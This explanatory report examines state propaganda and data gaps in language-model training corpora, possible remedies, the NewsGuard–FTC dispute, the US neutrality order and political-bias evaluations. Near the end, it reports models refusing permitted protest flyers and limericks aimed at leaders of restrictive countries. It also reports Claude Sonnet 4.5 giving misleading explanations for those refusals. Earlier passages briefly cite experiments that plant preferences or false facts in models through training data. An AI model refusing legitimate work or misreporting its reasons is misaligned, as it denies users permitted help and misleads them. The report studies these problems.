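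Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried something similar with real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test results of an ordinary model with a third less training data.

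The labels also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. When they put the address of a trivia site in front of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it answered 53.6% correctly. Wikipedia's address made toxic output much less likely. If this extends to politics, a developer could keep Xinhua's articles in the corpus and have the chatbot answer as if from an independent source. A user who wanted the state's version could presumably ask for it.

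However, nobody has tested whether labels work against propaganda, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. A label lets a model distinguish between sources but gives it no reason to distrust any of them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the useful facts were invented too, and the model saw each of them 100 times. State media are also very repetitive, so a model that learned on its own which labels to rely on might well rely on Xinhua's.

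Domain labels would also miss most of China's scripted news, for the same reason that exclusion lists do. Developers would have to match the text itself and add a label such as "shares long passages with a state script", which would be more useful but much more work. Labelling Clock Tower X's sites would be easy, since a developer would only have to copy the disclosure from the footer before discarding the rest of the page.

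*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found another problem with labelling in experiments on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up as prompts grew longer. This could matter for political questions to chatbots, many of which are only a few words long.

Labels are easier to correct than deletions, because the text stays in the corpus. If a rating turns out to be wrong, the developer can relabel the text before training the next model.

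### Changing the weights

A developer can also keep every document in the corpus but change how often each one is used in training. Repeating independent sources or sampling state sources less often reduces a flood's share of the training data.

The arithmetic quickly becomes awkward. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in FineWeb's English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This looks like a flood. But state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives the following shares of the whole corpus:

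| Type of state media | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent, such as the BBC | 0.22% | 0.013% |

The controlled outlets' share hardly changed, while the independent outlets' share fell almost to zero. The researchers attribute the steep fall after 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers. To restore the independent outlets' 2013 share, a developer would have to use each of their remaining pages 16 or 17 times. Mohri and colleagues cite research that found repeating text helped less after about four passes. Older crawls contain more of the independent pages, but nothing about later events.

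Repeating one side's articles cannot balance a topic that side has not covered. For a case study of the war between Russia and Ukraine, the same researchers compared 215,984 different English articles from controlled Russian outlets with 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. Giving the two sides equal shares would mean using each Ukrainian article 53 times or discarding 98% of the Russian ones. When the researchers sorted the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 contained facts only from the Russian side, so no weighting of these two sources could balance those topics. A real corpus is less lopsided because private and foreign outlets cover many of the same topics.

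Equal shares don't guarantee accurate answers either. In a retrieval experiment, the researchers asked four models about 251 disputed territories and let them consult state media. When the models could read only outlets from the country whose language was used in the question, their answers varied more between languages. When they could read every claimant's outlets, their answers were more consistent but agreed least with Wikipedia. Weighting might work differently in training, but averaging several governments' claims is not an obvious way to get accurate answers.

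### Adding text to fill a gap

Deleting, labelling and weighting documents only affect what the developer already has. They cannot restore a fact recorded only in the missing documents, so someone has to find that information elsewhere and add it to the training data.

The cheapest source of missing text is an older crawl, followed by a publisher's archive. Licensing can recover journalism that publishers have withheld from crawlers. It helps less with text that people were afraid to publish, although exile newspapers and human rights groups may hold some of it. Licensing also favours publishers big enough to negotiate.

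Translation could help when a subject is well covered in one language but not in another. In the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted news in Chinese changed the model's Chinese answers more than its English ones, so criticism that exists only in English may not fully affect answers in Chinese. Translating the English reports would add that criticism to the Chinese part of the corpus. It would also reproduce the priorities of foreign correspondents, who write a lot about dissidents and little about subjects such as rural pensions.

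For a true data void, a developer could pay reporters to investigate, but one article would probably not be enough for training. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, it took roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents to make a model accept a single false fact, and a true but obscure one might take a similar number. The developer would then have to generate thousands of variations on the article, which is the same technique as flooding but with a better source. It would be far cheaper to publish the article openly and let chatbots retrieve it.

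All of these methods require someone to choose the text, and the corpus gives little guidance. For the protest with 40 Chinese documents, the comparison with the earthquake suggests that about 960 are missing, but it doesn't show what they would have contained. Some of the missing writers would have condemned the police, some would have defended them, and some would have complained about the traffic. If the developer fills the gap with testimony from exiles, the new documents may all be accurate and still give a false impression of what people in the province thought.

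Deleting text is an editorial choice too, but a developer can at least state a rule for it, such as removing copies or sites on a published list. Adding text takes more editorial judgment, because the developer has to decide which events deserve coverage, whose account to use and how much space to give it. Leaving gaps left by censorship unfilled doesn't avoid the problem, because the corpus then keeps the censor's choices. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* recommends that developers document what their data contains, which seems the least they could do for text they have added themselves. It does not recommend equal shares for every view, which it considers neither achievable nor always desirable.

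### Correcting the model afterwards

Post-training is cheaper than rebuilding a corpus, and some evidence suggests that it can weaken what a model learned earlier. In the two largest models that Graf and colleagues trained, a planted brand preference almost disappeared after post-training when the planted text had no markers to make it look like a conversation. State news also lacks such markers, so post-training may weaken its influence too. But these models were small, and the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted in larger models persisted after post-training.

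Post-training probably works best for teaching general habits. A developer can train a model to attribute claims and note whether anyone has confirmed them, which is useful even for stories that appear after training ends. Correcting opinions one subject at a time is harder, because the developer has to know which subjects need correcting in every language the model uses. Post-training can't restore facts missing from the corpus unless its examples contain them.

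Post-training can also add a slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that political documents were rarer in Olmo 3's post-training data than in its pretraining data, but more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the first set of post-training examples, compared with 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus. The model's stances already leaned the same way before post-training, so the examples may have strengthened that lean more than they created it.

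| Remedy | Against a flood | Against a gap | Slant it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding domains | Good for known networks, poor for text that has spread to ordinary sites | None, and can widen gaps in small languages | The list-maker's judgement of each outlet |
| Deduplication | Good for copies, poor for rewritten or translated text | None | Keeps pages that stay online if applied only within each crawl |
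| Quality filters | Poor, since polished propaganda passes | None, and may remove eyewitness accounts | Favours formal, impersonal writing |
| Source labels | Promising but untested | None | The choice of labels |
| Changing weights | Good if the developer can identify the flood | Partial, if some documents survive | The choice of target shares |
| Adding text | Partial, since it dilutes the flood | The only remedy for missing facts | The choice of subjects, authors and amounts |
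| Post-training | Partial, and uncertain in large models | None, unless the examples supply the facts | The views in the examples |

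## Who decides which sources count as reliable

Most of these remedies depend on someone judging which outlets are reliable. Few developers want to rate thousands of news sites themselves, but they can buy ratings. NewsGuard, one of the best-known sellers, has been in a dispute with US officials since late 2024 over whether its ratings are politically biased. The US government has also set a neutrality standard for the models it buys.

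### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard, which ran the March 2025 audit of ten chatbots, has journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner. It also keeps a catalogue of false claims circulating online. AI companies can license both. They can use the scores to choose which sites to train on or cite, and the catalogue to test a model's answers or block false ones. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to advertising agencies whose clients don't want to appear on unreliable sites, and the dispute is mainly about that business.

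According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, Andrew Ferguson accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Ferguson now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. Also in November 2024, Brendan Carr, now chair of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to technology companies that NewsGuard was part of a "censorship cartel". In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing the company for its journalism.

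NewsGuard says that its criteria are transparent and apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores. In its petition against the demand, NewsGuard (2026) pointed out that it rates the conservative Fox News above the liberal MSNBC. The FTC rejected the petition and denied retaliating. It said it needed the records to investigate whether advertising agencies had illegally colluded in boycotts, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index, whose data-void audit produced the 70% figure, received a similar demand.

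The FTC withdrew all three demands in April 2026, after settling with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. Under the settlement, these companies may not direct clients' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or adherence to journalistic standards unless a client explicitly asks. The FTC had already imposed a similar condition on Omnicom when approving its merger with Interpublic. NewsGuard argues that these conditions harm it more than the demand did, because they keep agencies from buying its ratings.

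A judge refused to suspend the Omnicom condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but allowed the company to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) covers the October 6 hearing. The judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that received the third demand, was more successful in its own case. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, a court blocked the demand as probable retaliation, and an appeals panel voted two to one to leave that decision in force.

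None of this shows whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased. If conservative sites scored lower on average, the raters might be unfair or the sites might be less accurate. Fox News scoring above MSNBC shows only that NewsGuard doesn't put every conservative outlet below every liberal one. A more informative test would be to remove the outlets' names from a sample of articles and have people from both parties check them against the same criteria, though this wouldn't cover criteria that apply to the whole site, such as disclosure of ownership.

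The FTC's concern about collusion is worth taking seriously for AI, even if its treatment of NewsGuard was retaliatory. One developer's choice of a ratings company is an ordinary business decision, but if every large developer used the same list, a mistake by the ratings company could remove an outlet from nearly all the major models. The FTC's orders cover advertising agencies, so AI companies can still buy the ratings, but they have seen that being associated with them can lead to FTC action.

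### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

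Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (October 2025) noted that it still wasn't clear how a company could comply. The guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025 mostly requires documents. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, technical documentation such as a model card, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for more, such as bias test results.

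Defenders of the order see it as an ordinary purchasing standard, since the government can decide what it wants from a product and a company that disagrees can sell to someone else. Critics object that the order is supposed to be about neutrality but names only one ideology, which the president's party opposes, and leaves officials to decide what else counts as dogma. They also worry that a developer might adjust the model everyone uses, because training a separate one for federal customers is expensive.

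The word "intentionally" limits what the order can do about foreign propaganda. If Chinese state news made a model more favourable to Beijing without the developer intending it, as Waight and colleagues believe has happened, the model would not breach the neutrality principle, though it could still breach the truth-seeking principle if its answers were false.

China's requirement to uphold "core socialist values" also sets a broad political standard and relies on officials to interpret it. The two are very different in most other respects.

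| | US order | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| What officials check | Mostly the vendor's documents | Training data, filters and answers, including required refusals |
| Penalty | Loss of the contract, with the vendor paying the cost of removing the model | Orders to correct the model, suspension of the service, and prosecution where other laws apply |
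| Appeal | Contract appeals boards and federal courts | Administrative review and courts under Communist Party leadership |

An American company that fails the standard can keep offering its model to the public, while a Chinese company can't. American companies can also challenge officials before independent judges, though this can be slow. The FTC's demand to NewsGuard lasted almost eleven months, and the Omnicom condition was still in force when the appeal was heard.

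### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The Decoder lists the five faults that OpenAI's test looks for: dismissing the user's view, reinforcing it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing political questions without good reason. A language model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased). When users asked why the United States spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education, an answer that openly agreed with the criticism scored 0.67.

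OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. On its worst-case measure, the older o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. Even the reference answers did not score zero, as MediaPost notes, so the test has no perfectly neutral example for comparison. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

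Anthropic's test pairs opposite requests. In eWeek's example, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens it. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, then separately whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. Fortune (2025) gives these scores for even-handedness in November 2025:

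| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic at least did not rank its own model first. These models have all been superseded, but Anthropic has continued to cover political even-handedness in later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

Claude graded the answers and could have favoured its own style, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as well. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that only Claude marked as uneven, apparently because it gave more weight to whether the two matched in substance and quality. Two graders can therefore apply the same instructions differently. Using a competitor's model is a useful check, but Anthropic still chose the questions and defined fairness.

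The definition matters more than the grader. A model could write two equally polished essays on a dispute and include the same false claim in both. Pairs about American healthcare can't show whether a model repeats Chinese state phrasing when someone asks about Xinjiang in Chinese. A developer that trains a model to do well on its own test may improve the score without changing how the model handles other subjects.

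An alternative is to ask users. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that after a small change to the prompt, users saw many models as more neutral. Asking users takes the judgement away from the company, but it measures perceived fairness rather than accuracy. Readers who have spent years with a censored press might well see accurate criticism of their government as slanted.

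### Protest flyers and limericks

A model can do well on Anthropic's test and still treat some governments very differently from others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether models would criticise leaders in countries that punish such criticism. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and had no role in the research, which included one of Meta's models.

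In March 2026 the Board put seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies, including two for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The requests concerned four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five of these places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers made each request five times in English from an Australian internet address and collected 13,524 responses.

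On average, the models refused to produce critical material in 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages hide large differences between models. These are the eight for which the Board's text states both rates:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
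| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| One OpenAI model | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board's text identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2, but its separate figures for Taiwan imply that it was GPT-5 mini, so the report may have swapped the two in one place.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% on Anthropic's test, wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its explanations were also misleading, since it sometimes said that it could not write such material about any political leader, even though it wrote flyers against Trump. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) presents these results beside Anthropic's score. The results don't contradict the score, because the two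 tests measure different things, but they show that a high score guarantees little.

The Board's other results suggest that American models are not deferential to dictators. The models refused to give opinions 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive countries. When they answered, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries.

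Caution about users' safety could also explain some of the refusals. The flyer prompt says there is a protest in Thailand and doesn't mention that the user is in Australia. A flyer against the king could put someone in Thailand in prison for years. Most models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But a user in Brisbane who wants to protest outside a consulate gets the same refusal, which in effect applies Thai law in Australia.

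The refusals also don't closely follow the law. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above Turkey, one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Turkey's President Erdogan. The models may have learned to treat anything connected with Beijing as sensitive, or their safety training may just have been uneven.

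The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It suspects that models absorb some weak associations from training data and that post-training produces the more consistent patterns. Two models refused nothing, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem whatever the corpus contains. The percentages don't describe chatbots in general, because the researchers chose the ten places deliberately and tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off.

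### Three positions on neutrality

The companies, the White House and most of their critics agree that models should be fair to different political views, but disagree on whether a model can be neutral. The invented capture of Volnoye is a good test of each position because only Russian state sources reported it.

OpenAI's stated aim and the US order both treat neutrality as attainable, which is more plausible for some kinds of neutrality than for others. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and considered neutrality of effect impossible. A developer can follow the same procedure for every government and avoid intending to favour any of them, but it can't ensure that its model's answers leave everyone's political views unchanged. The US order mainly calls for neutrality of aim, and Anthropic's paired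 prompts come closest to testing neutrality of procedure.

For Volnoye, a neutral procedure might be to attribute every military claim to whoever made it and say whether any independent source has confirmed it. Claude did this in the answer that GDI counted as repeating the claim. The procedure works even when there is no other side to quote, and it would apply equally to a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry. But the model still has to judge which sources are independent, and the procedure would fail if it accepted a Pravda site as confirmation.

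Fisher, Appel and colleagues, including Roberts and Pan, argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can only approximate neutrality. They point out that a moderate position is still a position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human feedback add further biases. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a model can be more or less neutral even if it can't be completely neutral.

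They propose eight techniques, four of which concern individual answers. The table applies these four to a question about Volnoye.

| Technique | What the chatbot would do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The user may turn to the Russian sites instead |
| Avoidance | Describe the village without discussing its capture | The user learns nothing about the claim |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all the reasonable views | Only one account exists |
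| Transparency | Report the claim and point out its source's bias | The user may believe it anyway |

Transparency is the best choice here, although pluralism would often be better for a question about taxation or abortion. Fisher and colleagues expect developers to choose by context. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in response to 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. They acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective, so the test also depends on someone's judgment about how a model should respond.

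Some people would rely on disclosure and a variety of models instead of trying to make each model neutral. Fisher and colleagues describe two more techniques that support this approach. A developer could publish a "political nutrition label" that sets out a model's leanings and their likely sources, with different versions for different countries and languages. Users could then choose among models with different leanings, much as they choose newspapers. No company or government would have to define neutrality for everyone, a considerable advantage after the disputes over NewsGuard and "woke AI".

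This approach depends on the models being different, though. Fisher and colleagues cite research that most current models lean the same way, and many learn from the same Common Crawl pages. On Volnoye, ten models with different political outlooks would all find the same Russian reports. They might treat the reports differently, as Claude and Mistral did, but comparing their answers wouldn't give a user any new evidence. A label saying that a model leans left on economics wouldn't help either. It would be more useful to tell the user that the claim came from Russia's defence ministry and that nobody else has confirmed it.

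A chatbot can usually identify the source of a page it has retrieved, but perhaps not of a claim it learned in pretraining, unless the developer labelled the text. Turkmen is a harder case, because a developer who discarded everything from state outlets might have too little text left to teach a model the language. A developer who kept the state's text could label it and tell users what the model's Turkmen answers are based on. Those answers would still be slanted, but users would have some chance of recognising the slant.
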